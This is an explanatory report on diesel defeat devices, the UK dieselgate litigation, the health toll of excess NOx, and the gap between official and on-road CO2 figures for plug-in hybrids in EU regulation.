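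A car with a simple temperature window behaves the same way at 22 °C on the road and in the laboratory. At 5 °C it emits more NOx in both places. A laboratory could detect the window by cooling the room, but cooling alone would not detect software that recognised the test's speed schedule.

A carmaker can still choose a temperature window because it knows the temperature of the test. This is gaming if protecting the engine does not require such a narrow range, because the car gets a low NOx figure in the test without being clean in ordinary weather. Under Cockerill's definition, it is illegal only if the device's purpose is to do better in the test. The EU Court's definition gives more weight to the effect on normal driving, so buyers do not have to prove what the engineers intended.

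The distinction is less clear when a device depends on several conditions at once, because each may be common on the road but the combination may rarely occur outside the test. Both devices that Cockerill found unlawful were of this kind.

The first was in a Mercedes E-Class. It kept the engine's coolant at 70 °C, whereas the thermostat would normally have let it reach 95 °C. Other software reduced recirculation as the engine warmed up, so a cooler engine could keep using more of it. The device operated only if all of these conditions were met:

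- The outside air was between 15 and 35 °C.
- The air entering the engine was between 15 and 50 °C.
- The oil was below 81 °C.
- The engine was running at less than 3,000 revolutions per minute, with limited fuel injection.
- The air pressure was above 800 hPa.

The device also had a timer. For starting temperatures between 20 and 30 °C, it switched off after 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, sooner after warmer starts. The NEDC test lasted 1,180 seconds, so the device stayed on throughout the test and for at least two minutes afterwards.

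Mercedes argued that the software responded to the same conditions in the same way everywhere, and the device operated in one road test at 16–19 °C. But the tests showed that it was otherwise little used outside the laboratory, and the company's expert could not credibly explain it. Cockerill concluded that the device recognised the laboratory test by its conditions. She did not find that it made the NOx controls less effective in the sample car, but her definition did not require that. Mercedes had removed the device in a software update in December 2015.

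The second device was in two Peugeot-Citroën sample cars that met the Euro 5 standard. It split the main injection of fuel into two parts when seven conditions were met, all of which coincided with the most demanding part of the NEDC. A timer then limited its use, and in road tests it operated for only one second. According to *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling that summarises the judgment, the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. Cockerill nevertheless found it unlawful because it gave its greatest benefit in the NEDC.

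That finding makes her purpose requirement less strict than it first appears. She judged the Peugeot-Citroën device largely by how closely its settings matched the test, even though the device had another engineering purpose. A court could apply the same reasoning to a very narrow temperature window, but ordinary driving falls within a single temperature range far more often than it satisfies seven conditions and a timer.

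### How much depends on the definition

Cockerill also recorded what she would have decided under a broader definition. The table uses Constable's summary of those findings. The numbers of devices upheld come from a summary by Brick Court Chambers (2026), a group of barristers.

| Carmaker | Devices alleged | Found unlawful | Unlawful under a broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
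| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The broader definition would have raised the total for these four companies from 2 to 12 out of 32. The owners' lawyers took the findings to mean that 12 of the 20 sample cars would have had an illegal device. Constable's summary lists none for Ford, but the High Court's official press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), says that every lead manufacturer would have had at least one.

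Most of the allegations would still have failed, often for lack of proof that a particular device increased NOx. A car has many settings that affect its emissions, and a road test measures their combined result. Cockerill found none of the methods for isolating one setting fully satisfactory, and thought studying the software without test data would rarely be enough. The carmakers therefore succeeded partly because it was hard to prove what each device did, rather than because evidence showed their cars were clean.

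### Appeals and damages

The ruling also affects roughly 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* reported that a lawyer for the owners said the ruling made Britain the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could freely build and sell cars with such devices. That overstates its effect on new cars, because the sample vehicles date from 2012 to 2017 and the testing rules have since become much stricter.

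On 8 October 2026, Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal and said they would have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers say they intend to apply (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). In October the carmakers also asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the owners warned that their insurance might not cover the bill (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

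The owners had also asked the court to postpone the damages trial, due to begin on 26 October, until after any appeal. In August Constable postponed it for the other manufacturers but not for Mercedes, which faces about 450,000 claimants. The owners say the device that Cockerill found in the E-Class was in at least half of the cars at issue.

The owners argue that a car with an illegal device was worth much less than they paid for it. In November Mercedes told the court that it owed them nothing because they had lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. Carmakers have also argued that updates removed any illegal devices and that owners had full use of their cars. Even if Cockerill's finding survives an appeal, the owners still have to prove a financial loss. She rejected the argument that an illegal device automatically breaches the sales contract,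 so any contract claim would also need further evidence, such as evidence of what buyers knew and what the sellers had promised.

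## What the excess nitrogen oxides did to air and health

Europe's total NOx emissions fell while diesels spread, but much less than the limits were meant to achieve, and the air beside busy roads improved least. Modelling studies attribute about 1,200 early deaths to the excess NOx from Volkswagen cars sold in Germany, and 38,000 in 2015 alone to the excess from diesel cars, trucks and buses in 11 large markets. The best evidence that the extra pollution harmed people comes from births in the United States, although the effect found there is much larger than the models would predict.

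### Falling emissions and roadside air

Most kinds of air pollution from transport in the EU have declined since 1990, and cleaner exhaust from road vehicles accounts for the largest part of the decline, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA). Much of the decline came from fitting petrol cars with catalysts, as it did in Norway.

In *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016), the emissions researcher Jens Borken-Kleefeld explains that regulators expected NOx emissions on the road to fall in proportion to those in the emissions test. Since 1992, diesel cars' NOx emissions had fallen by 80% in the test but risen by 20% on the road.

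A European research centre, ETC/ACC (2010), examined ten years of measurements from monitoring stations near traffic. NOx had fallen significantly at 52% of the stations, but NO2 at only 25%. The centre blamed governments for starting late and underestimating what vehicles emitted on the road.

NO2 in the air fell more slowly than NOx because newer diesels emitted a larger share of their NOx as NO2. European law limits the sum of NO and NO2 in a car's exhaust, but in the air it limits NO2, which does far more harm to the lungs than NO. Older diesels emitted mostly NO. Newer ones had catalysts that removed carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel but also turned some of the NO into NO2. For example, if an older car emits 1,000 mg/km of NOx, a tenth of it NO2, and a newer car emits 700 mg/km, a quarter of it NO2, the newer car emits 30% less NOx but 75% more NO2.

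Forecasters expected high roadside NO2 to last until 2030, but they may have been too pessimistic. *Lower vehicular primary emissions of NO2 in Europe than assumed* analysed 130 million hourly readings from 61 urban areas and found that vehicles emitted less NO2 directly than official projections assumed.

Countries also missed their targets for total NOx. The EU as a whole was 17% over, and Germany, France and Austria were each at least 30% over, according to Transport & Environment's *Road transport drags down air pollution efforts*. Road transport, which produced more than 40% of the EU's NOx in 2009, was the main reason.

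### British roadside measurements

*The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise of diesel fuel* (Wilson, Farren and colleagues, 2023) used 604,435 measurements of cars passing 77 British roadside sites between 2012 and 2022. As each car crossed a beam of light, an instrument took 100 readings of its exhaust in half a second. A camera photographed the number plate, which the researchers used to identify the car's fuel, age and emission standard. The instrument measured pollutants relative to CO2, and the researchers converted the results to grams per kilometre using the car's speed, acceleration and estimated fuel use.

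About half of the measurements were complete enough to use for NOx. Each covers less than a second of driving, so it is a poor guide to any one car's emissions, but many together give a good estimate for a whole model year.

Diesels first registered in 2015 emitted an average of 635 mg/km of NOx. Those registered in 2022 emitted 182 mg/km, 71% less but still more than twice the Euro 6 limit. Between the 2005 and 2014 model years, NOx emissions fell by 28% for diesels and 53% for petrol cars, but by only 17% for the average car. The average improved less than either type because so many buyers were switching to diesel.

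Wilson and colleagues then calculated what would have happened with a different mix of diesel and petrol cars. They kept each fuel's measured emissions the same and assumed every car lasted 14 years, so the totals include projections to 2036.

| Scenario | Mix of diesel and petrol | NOx, 1999–2036 (thousand tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | as observed | 5,480 | – |
| No promotion of diesel | stays at its 1998–2000 level | 4,759 | −721 |
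| No collapse of diesel | stays at its 2013–2015 level | 5,521 | +41 |

Diesel's growth added 721,000 tonnes of NOx, more than all British sources emitted in 2021. The effect peaked in 2018, when road transport would have emitted almost 20% less NOx without that growth. Diesel's collapse after 2015 prevented only 41,000 tonnes, partly because new diesels by then emitted much less NOx than those sold during the boom, and partly because the collapse affected only seven model years.

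The "no promotion" scenario is misleadingly named because it removes all of diesel's growth after 2000, including growth due to better engines. CO2 policy probably caused less than a third of diesel's growth in Europe as a whole. If it caused a third of the growth in Britain, it would be responsible for about 240,000 tonnes, but its share there is unknown.

The figure of 41,000 tonnes probably understates the effect of the Volkswagen scandal, which also pushed carmakers to clean up new diesels sooner. But petrol cars emit more ammonia, which helps form fine particles, and Wilson and colleagues could not say whether the move back to petrol reduced particles overall.

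### How a model turns emissions into deaths

Nobody can identify a person who died because of a particular car's NOx. Researchers instead calculate how many more deaths to expect, starting with the extra emissions:

excess NOx = (NOx on the road − legal limit) × distance driven

A computer model of the atmosphere then divides the map into cells and simulates how wind and chemical reactions spread and change the gas. Some NOx reacts with ammonia, much of it from farms, to form fine particles of ammonium nitrate. In sunlight NOx can also produce ozone. The researchers combine the change in each cell with the number of people living there:

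extra deaths = people × usual death rate × increase in risk

The estimated increase in risk comes from earlier studies that followed large groups of people in more and less polluted places. One commonly used figure is 11% more deaths from heart and circulatory disease for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air (µg/m³).

Suppose NOx from diesels raises the particle level by 0.05 µg/m³ in a region with a million adults, of whom 5,000 die of these diseases each year. The risk of death rises by about 0.05%, which means between two and three extra deaths a year. No hospital could detect that increase, but the totals become large because the pollution reaches hundreds of millions of people.

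### Three estimates of the death toll

*Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) models the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covers diesel cars, vans, trucks and buses in 11 markets with about 80% of the world's diesel vehicle sales. The newest estimate is in *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices*, by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group.

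| Estimate | Vehicles | Period | Early deaths (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chossière and colleagues | Volkswagen group cars in Germany | 2008–2015 | 1,200 (130–2,800) |
| Anenberg and colleagues | all diesel road vehicles in 11 markets | 2015 | 38,000 (23,000–47,000) |
| CREA | suspect diesels in the EU and UK | 2009–2040 | 205,000 (123,000–356,000) |

The Volkswagens emitted about 850 mg of NOx per km on the road, against a limit of 180. Over 354 billion km, they emitted 240,000 tonnes more NOx than the limit allowed. About 60% of the harm to health fell outside Germany, because the particles that form from NOx drift across borders. Chossière and colleagues attribute 500 deaths to the pollution in Germany, 160 in Poland and 84 in France. Those who died lost about 11 years of life on average.

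They also estimated that repairing the cars by the end of 2017 would prevent 2,600 later deaths if the repairs brought NOx down to the limit. Roadside measurements cited by Wilson and colleagues showed that repairs to Volkswagen's British cars cut NOx by only 30–36%. If the German repairs worked equally well, they removed 38–46% of the excess and prevented roughly 1,000 to 1,200 deaths.

Trucks and buses produced more than three-quarters of the excess NOx in the 11 markets. The EU was the exception, where cars and vans caused six in ten of the deaths from excess NOx, according to the ICCT (2017). Anenberg and colleagues blame most of the excess on weak official tests, which legally allowed vehicles to emit more on the road. The 38,000 deaths across the 11 markets were therefore not mainly the result of cheating or car taxes.

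CREA counted emissions more than twice the legal limit as excess and treated them as probable signs of a defeat device. It put the deaths so far at 124,000 in the report's press release, *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK so far* (2025). ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, commissioned the work. The emissions may well have caused deaths on this scale, but high NOx on the road does not by itself prove that a car has an illegal device, as the London case showed.

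### Where the uncertainty lies

The range for the German Volkswagens is so wide partly because Chossière and colleagues had only 21 road measurements, from six cars. From these, they estimated that the fleet's excess NOx could be anything from 28,000 to 440,000 tonnes. Anenberg and colleagues drew on more than 30 studies of thousands of vehicles, but their narrower range covers only uncertainty about the link between pollution and death, not about emissions or the weather model.

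Both teams assumed that ammonium nitrate is as harmful as other fine particles. If it is less harmful than others, such as soot, their figures are too high, since particles account for most of the deaths.

Chossière and colleagues' main estimates also leave out any deaths that NO2 causes directly. Researchers disagree about how many there are, because people who breathe a lot of NO2 usually breathe other traffic pollution too. When the team included these deaths, they found another 1,300, roughly doubling the total. Nearly all of the additional deaths were in Germany, because NO2 does most of its harm close to the road.

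The models even show opposite effects on ozone. Anenberg and colleagues attribute about 10% of the EU's ozone deaths to excess diesel NOx. Chossière and colleagues found that the Volkswagens' NOx slightly reduced ozone in most of Europe, preventing 28 deaths. NOx can destroy ozone where the air already contains a lot of NOx. The global model used by Anenberg and colleagues may have blurred this effect because its cells were about 200 km across, compared with about 25 km in Chossière and colleagues' model.

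Both teams counted only NOx above the legal limit, so a diesel car that just met the diesel limit, which was looser than the petrol one, would add nothing to either death toll. Their estimates therefore omit part of the harm from switching to diesel, and the British calculation includes that part.

### Births in American counties

Alexander and Schwandt (2019), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, looked for harm in health records rather than assuming, as models do, that pollution causes a certain number of deaths. They used the spread of about 608,000 diesels with cheating software, mostly Volkswagens but also some Fiat Chryslers, across the United States from 2008 to 2015.

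They counted the cheating diesels per 1,000 cars in each county and compared the numbers with air quality and with every birth conceived between 2007 and 2015. The calculation took this form:

outcome = effect of cheating diesels + effect of their petrol versions + county's usual level + national level that month + other local factors

Like Gerlagh and colleagues' comparison of 15 EU countries, this method accounts for permanent differences between places and for changes that affected all of them at once. The table shows the effect of one more cheating diesel per 1,000 cars. The infant mortality figure comes from the published version of *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (2022).

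| Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|
| Fine particles (air quality index) | 2.0% |
| Ozone (air quality index) | 1.3% |
| Babies weighing less than 2.5 kg | 1.9% |
| Infant mortality | 1.7% |
| Young children's emergency visits for asthma (five states) | 8.0% |

In total, Alexander and Schwandt attribute 38,611 low-weight births to the cars.

The most convincing check is the petrol versions of the same models, which sold in similar, mostly well-off counties but lacked the software that cheated emissions tests. Their spread had no harmful effect on air or births. If the kind of family that buys a new Volkswagen explained the results, the petrol cars should have shown the same pattern. Birth weights in the affected counties also showed no sign of worsening before the diesels arrived. The public did not know the diesels were dirty, so people had no reason to avoid them.

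This makes the American study stronger evidence of cause than the models, which take the link between pollution and death from other research. But its estimates are surprisingly large, given that earlier models put the deaths from Volkswagen's American cars at only 46 to 59. In a county with 10 µg/m³ of fine particles, the 2% increase linked to one cheating car per 1,000 is 0.2 µg/m³. At the risk used for Germany, that means about 0.2% more deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The United States has roughly 800,000 such deaths a year, so one cheating car per 1,000 nationwide would cause well over 1,000 extra deaths annually.

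Alexander and Schwandt argue that the 2% is plausible. One cheating diesel emitted as much NOx as 44 to 150 petrol cars, so they expected one more cheating diesel per 1,000 cars to raise fine particles by 0.2% to 6%. The top of that range is too high because it assumes that all the particles cars cause rise in proportion to NOx, including those that come from other pollutants in the exhaust. Some other change in these counties may have inflated the estimates, or the models may miss pollution close to roads. The study is good evidence that the cheating diesels harmed children, but weaker evidence of how many they harmed.

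### The harm compared with the CO2 saved

None of these studies weighs the health damage against the CO2 that diesels saved, but their figures allow a rough comparison. If each diesel replaced a petrol car emitting 150 g/km of CO2 and emitted 15% less, it would save 4.5 tonnes of CO2 over 200,000 km. Wilson and colleagues used the British government's figure of £8,148 for the damage from each tonne of NOx. They found that diesels emitted between 57 and 926 mg/km more NOx than petrol cars, depending on the model year.

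Under the same assumption, the German Volkswagens saved about 8 million tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2015. Chossière and colleagues put the cost of the lost years of life at €1.9 billion. The last column shows how much a tonne of CO2 must be worth for the saving to equal the harm.

| Case | Cost of extra NOx | CO2 saved | Break-even value per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British diesel, smallest NOx gap | £93 | 4.5 tonnes | £21 |
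| British diesel, largest NOx gap | £1,509 | 4.5 tonnes | £335 |
| German Volkswagens, 2008–2015 | €1.9 billion | 8 million tonnes | about €240 |

The studies of France's feebate and the EU's fleet targets valued CO2 at €28 to €60 per tonne. At those values, the harm from the German cars' NOx was several times the benefit from their lower CO2 emissions, even counting only the NOx above the limit. This result is far from certain, because at the low end of Chossière and colleagues' range, a CO2 value of €26 per tonne would be enough for the benefit to offset the harm. Including the direct effects of NO2 would roughly double the central figure. Switching to the cleanest British diesels could be worthwhile at an ordinary CO2 price.

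These figures include diesels that people would have bought without the tax reforms. The Irish evaluation found that Ireland's reform caused a net loss, mostly from diesel exhaust. Durrmeyer found a small net gain from the reform in France, where few buyers changed fuel.

Excess NOx also has a small effect on the climate. Some of the particles it forms reflect sunlight, and it changes the amounts of methane and ozone in the air. Anenberg and colleagues estimate that the net effect is a cooling equal to about 0.5% of the warming from the CO2 that people have added to the atmosphere.

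## On-road testing, and the gap in plug-in hybrids

Since September 2017 the EU has tested the NOx emissions of new diesel models on real roads as well as in the laboratory, and new diesels have become much cleaner. A car's official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. It is now fairly realistic for petrol and diesel cars, but not for plug-in hybrids, which combine an engine with a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted about six times their official CO2 figures on the road.

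### Repairing the old diesels

After the scandal, Volkswagen recalled about 8.5 million cars in the EU. Most received only new software, which removed the separate road mode. Cars with the 1.6-litre engine also got a small mesh tube that steadied the incoming air, so the engine's computer could measure it more accurately.

These repairs only partly worked. Wilson and colleagues cite a 30–36% cut in NOx emissions for British cars. After a cut of that size, a Volkswagen that had emitted the German average of 850 mg/km would still emit about 545 to 595 mg/km, more than three times its limit. A likely reason is that the new software had its own temperature window, which was at issue in the Austrian cases of 2022.

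In the United States most owners sold their cars back to Volkswagen instead. Regulators let the company repair and resell some of these cars even where the repair could not bring their NOx emissions down to the original limit. The $2.7 billion fund to reduce NOx from other sources was meant to make up for the excess.

### NOx tests on the road

In the on-road test, the car carries a portable analyser connected to its exhaust pipe. The analyser measures the concentration of NOx, a flow meter measures the volume of exhaust, and a satellite receiver records the car's speed and position. The tester multiplies concentration by flow to get the mass of NOx, then divides it by the distance driven.

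The driver can choose the route and drives in ordinary traffic, but a trip counts only if it stays within certain boundaries. As the rules stood in 2021:

- The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes, split about equally between town, country and motorway speeds, with at least 16 km of each.
- The outside temperature is between 0 and 30 °C and the altitude no more than 700 metres.
- An extended range runs from −7 to 35 °C and up to 1,300 metres, but the tester divides any emissions measured there by 1.6.

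No two test trips follow the same sequence of speeds, so software like Volkswagen's has no fixed schedule to recognise. Designing emissions controls to work fully only above 15 °C is also risky for the carmaker, because the test may take place at 5 °C. But carmakers can still design cars to limit emissions only within the range of conditions the test covers. A car could emit a lot of NOx at −10 °C, or on a series of short trips from a cold start, and still pass.

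The first on-road limits were much looser than the laboratory limit. The Commission multiplied the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor", partly because portable equipment is less precise and partly to give carmakers time to redesign their engines.

| New models from | All new cars from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, diesel (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
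| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restricted polluting cars, challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with them, holding that the Commission had no power to use a technical regulation to loosen the limit of 80 mg/km, which the European Parliament and the member states had set. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the cities were not entitled to bring the case. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the factor of 2.1 no longer applied to new cars.

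The cities had a good legal argument, but even the loose factor was a large improvement on having no road limit. In Wilson and colleagues' roadside measurements, diesels first registered in 2022 emitted 71% less NOx than those from 2015. Their average of 182 mg/km was still about 60% above the 114 mg/km limit for new cars that year. The cars may still have passed the on-road test, which averages emissions over a whole trip, whereas the roadside measurements captured a moment of driving. The results suggest that a car can pass the test and still emit well above the limit in some ordinary conditions.

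### Checking cars already on sale

Regulation 2018/858, in force since September 2020, strengthened Europe's weak checks on cars after sale. It requires member states to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year. The Commission can also test cars itself, order EU-wide recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

By 2016 the EU had adopted a disclosure rule similar to the American one for emission software. Volkswagen broke the American rule for years, so disclosure is useful mainly when someone also tests cars independently.

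### The new laboratory test

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers about 23 km instead of 11, and includes harder acceleration and higher speeds. It also has stricter rules for the coasting test, which carmakers had used to lower their CO2 figures.

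Since 2021, new cars with engines have also had to carry a meter that records their total fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and inspectors read the meters unless the owner objects, and some cars send the data wirelessly. The *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) used these records to compare official and on-road CO2 emissions for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more on the road and diesels 18.1% more. The gap had been around 40% under the NEDC, so the new test roughly halved it.

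The first data covered only 7.2% of the cars registered that year, and the petrol and diesel cars among them were about 7% heavier than average. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used records from about 8 million cars, weighted to match actual sales. Excluding plug-in hybrids, it found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Records that German drivers posted online also showed the gap rising slowly.

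The gap for the fleet as a whole widened between 2018 and 2023. A constant gap of 19% would have mattered little for the fleet targets, because official and on-road emissions would have fallen by the same percentage. Instead, the average official CO2 figure of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by only 15%. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by 1%. Nearly all of the real improvement therefore came from people buying electric cars.

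### Euro 7 and the decline of diesel

The next emission standard, Euro 7, has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026. It will apply to all new cars from 29 November 2027, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*. It changes little for exhaust NOx. Eight car-making countries, including France and Italy, persuaded the other member states to keep the Euro 6 limits, as CarExpert reported during the negotiations, so a diesel is still allowed to emit more NOx than a petrol car. But Euro 7 sets the first limits on particles from brakes and requires every new model's fuel meter to send its data wirelessly.

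Diesels made up about a quarter of the new petrol, diesel and plug-in hybrid cars in the Commission's 2021 data. By 2025 they made up about 9% of all new cars in the EU, down from more than half at their peak. Plug-in hybrids also made up 9% that year, according to newmobility.news (2026).

### How a plug-in hybrid gets its official figure

A plug-in hybrid emits almost no CO2 while it runs on its battery, and about as much as an ordinary car once the battery is empty. The laboratory measures both, but cannot know how often an owner will charge the car. The rules therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the utility factor:

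official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

The utility factor depends on how far the car travels in the test before its battery runs down. The regulation divides this distance by a fixed reference distance and uses a curve to convert the result into a share. A longer reference distance gives a lower share. The reference distance was originally 800 km. The EU raised it to 2,200 km for new models in 2025 and planned a second increase to 4,260 km.

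Suppose two plug-in hybrids emit nothing on the battery and 160 g/km with the engine. One runs for 70 km on a full battery and the other for 100 km. The regulation's curve gives these results:

| Rule | Assumed electric share, 70 km | Official CO2, 70 km (g/km) | Assumed electric share, 100 km | Official CO2, 100 km (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 26 | 90% | 16 |
| First correction, 2025 | 54% | 73 | 66% | 55 |
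| Second correction, as planned | 34% | 105 | 44% | 89 |

The official CO2 figure for the car with the shorter range rises from 26 to 105 g/km without any change to its engine, its battery or the way people drive it.

The laboratory temperature also makes these cars' emissions look lower. The ICCT's *Plug-in hybrid vehicle CO2 emissions* (2021) describes one car whose emissions, calculated much as in the official test, were 57 g/km at 35 °C, 34% higher than at the normal test temperature of 23 °C. With its battery empty, it emitted about 190 g/km. The ICCT recommended adding hot and cold tests with the air conditioning on.

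### What the fuel meters recorded

On-road emissions have hardly changed since the meters arrived, while the official figures have kept falling. The 2021 row below comes from the Commission, and the others come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E).

| Year of registration | Official CO2 (g/km) | On-road CO2 (g/km) | On-road as a multiple of official |
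|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.6 | 139.4 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The Commission found that emissions were 3.5 times the official figure, or about 250% higher. However, it wrote that they were "3.5 times" higher, and later authors have misquoted this as 350% higher.

Some of the increase may reflect changes in the sample. Mercedes made 39% of the plug-in hybrids in the 2021 data, and the 2024 figures come from 220,000 cars. But Díaz and colleagues adjusted for which models people bought and still found a steep rise, from 265% above the official figure for cars registered in 2021 to 401% above it for those registered in 2023.

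The main cause is that owners charge their cars much less than the rules assumed. An engine that emits 160 g/km in the laboratory would emit about 192 g/km on the road if it exceeded its laboratory figure by a fifth, as ordinary cars do. A plug-in hybrid with that engine would average 145 g/km if it used the engine for about three-quarters of the distance and its battery for the rest. T&E (2025) put the electric share at 27%, while the rules assumed 84%.

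Drivers who pay for their own petrol and have cheap electricity at home save money by charging. Many plug-in hybrids are company cars, whose drivers often don't pay for fuel and so lack this incentive. The buyer can get a tax break for the car's low CO2 figure even if the driver never plugs it in.

Regulators based the official CO2 figures for plug-in hybrids on a wrong assumption about how much drivers would use the battery. They published that assumption and let carmakers design cars around it, whereas Volkswagen hid what its software did. A larger battery lowers the official figure whether or not anyone charges it, and its weight can raise fuel use when the engine is running. From 2023 to 2024 the official figure fell by about 15% while on-road emissions rose by 5%. The result is the same as gaming the test, but a carmaker that fitted a larger battery may honestly have expected drivers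 to use it.

Even with this gap, the plug-in hybrids in the 2024 data emitted 14% less CO2 on the road than conventional cars, at 145 g/km compared with 169. That is close to the advantage a diesel has over a petrol car. A given driver would not necessarily cut emissions by 14% by choosing a plug-in hybrid, because plug-in hybrids tend to be heavier and their buyers might not otherwise have chosen a typical conventional car.

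### The fight over the second correction

The second correction was due to apply to new models from 29 November 2026. One day earlier the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. According to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, the Commission had confirmed the original date as recently as June.

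The change would apply retroactively from 29 November, but member states and the European Parliament can still object (Business Quarter, *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes*, 2026). The committee of national representatives that deals with vehicle approval is due to vote on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (2026) by the pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl.

For 2025 to 2029, the EU-wide fleet target is 93.6 g/km, adjusted for each carmaker, and the fine for exceeding it is still €95 per gram per car. In 2025 lawmakers eased the rule by letting companies average their results over three years. Under the first correction, the car with a range of 100 km in the example counts as 55 g/km, well below the target, and so helps the company meet it. Under the second, it would count as 89 g/km and barely help. For a company above its target, the difference of 34 g/km is worth about €3,200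 per car in fines, more than the €2,600 saved by selling a diesel instead of a petrol car in the earlier example.

The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges because of the 80 km condition. Germany's carmakers' association, the VDA, says the delay will help suppliers and keep plug-in hybrids attractive to buyers. T&E replies that the correction would only bring official figures closer to the measured ones, and that delaying it rewards cars that pollute almost as much as conventional ones.

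A longer electric range probably helps drivers who charge every night, since it covers more of their trips, but not those who never charge. Official emissions figures fell between 2021 and 2024 while emissions on the road did not, so it is doubtful that range alone will solve the problem. The Commission's case would be stronger if it had tied the delay to measured electric driving, which the fuel meters already record.

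*Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025), by the German research institute Öko-Institut, finds that plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to European carmakers' compliance with the fleet targets. It estimates that suspending the corrections altogether could add up to 25 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany alone. The proposed delay should add less, because the first correction stays in place and the second still applies to cars with shorter ranges. Even both corrections together would not close the gap, according to the Öko-Institut.

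Díaz and colleagues instead propose that, if the gap between a carmaker's official and on-road emissions grows, the EU should lower that company's later CO2 targets by the same proportion. Carmakers object to being held responsible for drivers who don't charge. They don't control what drivers do, but they decide how fast a car charges, how readily its engine cuts in, and which customers they sell it to. A rule based on the meters would give them a reason to use that influence. The Commission plans to update the utility factor regularly from on-road data starting in 2030, which would have part of the same effect, though for all carmakers together.

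### The targets for 2035

The utility factor will matter more if the EU weakens its 2035 target. The law still requires new cars to emit no CO2 from the exhaust by then, which rules out plug-in hybrids whatever their official figure. In December 2025 the Commission proposed allowing some emissions, and on 4 November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to go further. Its version would require a cut of 87.5% from the 2021 level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU could offset part of the remaining emissions. Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile*, notes that the 87.5% cut is more favourable to carmakers than the 90% in a Franco-German compromise three weeks earlier.

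The 2021 level was about 110 g/km, so a cut of 87.5% leaves an average of nearly 14 g/km. If a company's other cars were all electric, plug-in hybrids could make up about 25% of its sales if each counted as 55 g/km, about 15% at 89 g/km, and less than 10% at the 145 g/km that the meters recorded.

### France's score for making electric cars

An electric car counts as emitting zero CO2 in the fleet target, but making one usually emits 2 to 4 tonnes more CO2 than making a comparable petrol or diesel car. In January 2024 France began to take manufacturing emissions into account by limiting its electric car rebate to models that scored at least 60 out of 100 on an environmental scale.

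At least 70% of the score came from the estimated CO2 emitted in producing the car's materials and battery, assembling the car and shipping it to France. The rest could come from recycled or plant-based materials and a battery that is easy to repair. *The Trade-Off Between Decarbonization and Reshoring* (Malgouyres, Mayer and Nolden, 2025) lists the different emission factors that the state's environment agency used for each country. The last two columns apply some of these factors to an imaginary 1,600 kg electric car with 150 kg of aluminium and a 60 kWh battery.

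| Part of the score | Factor, France | Factor, China | Car made in France (tonnes of CO2) | Car made in China (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 8.6 kg per kg | 20 kg per kg | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Battery | 53 kg per kWh | 68 kg per kWh | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Assembly | 0.58 kg per kg of car | 1.60 kg per kg of car | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The same design therefore has a disadvantage of more than four tonnes if it is built in China, before counting shipping. Models that made up about 30% of French electric car sales in 2023 lost the rebate, including the popular Chinese-built Dacia Spring and MG 4.

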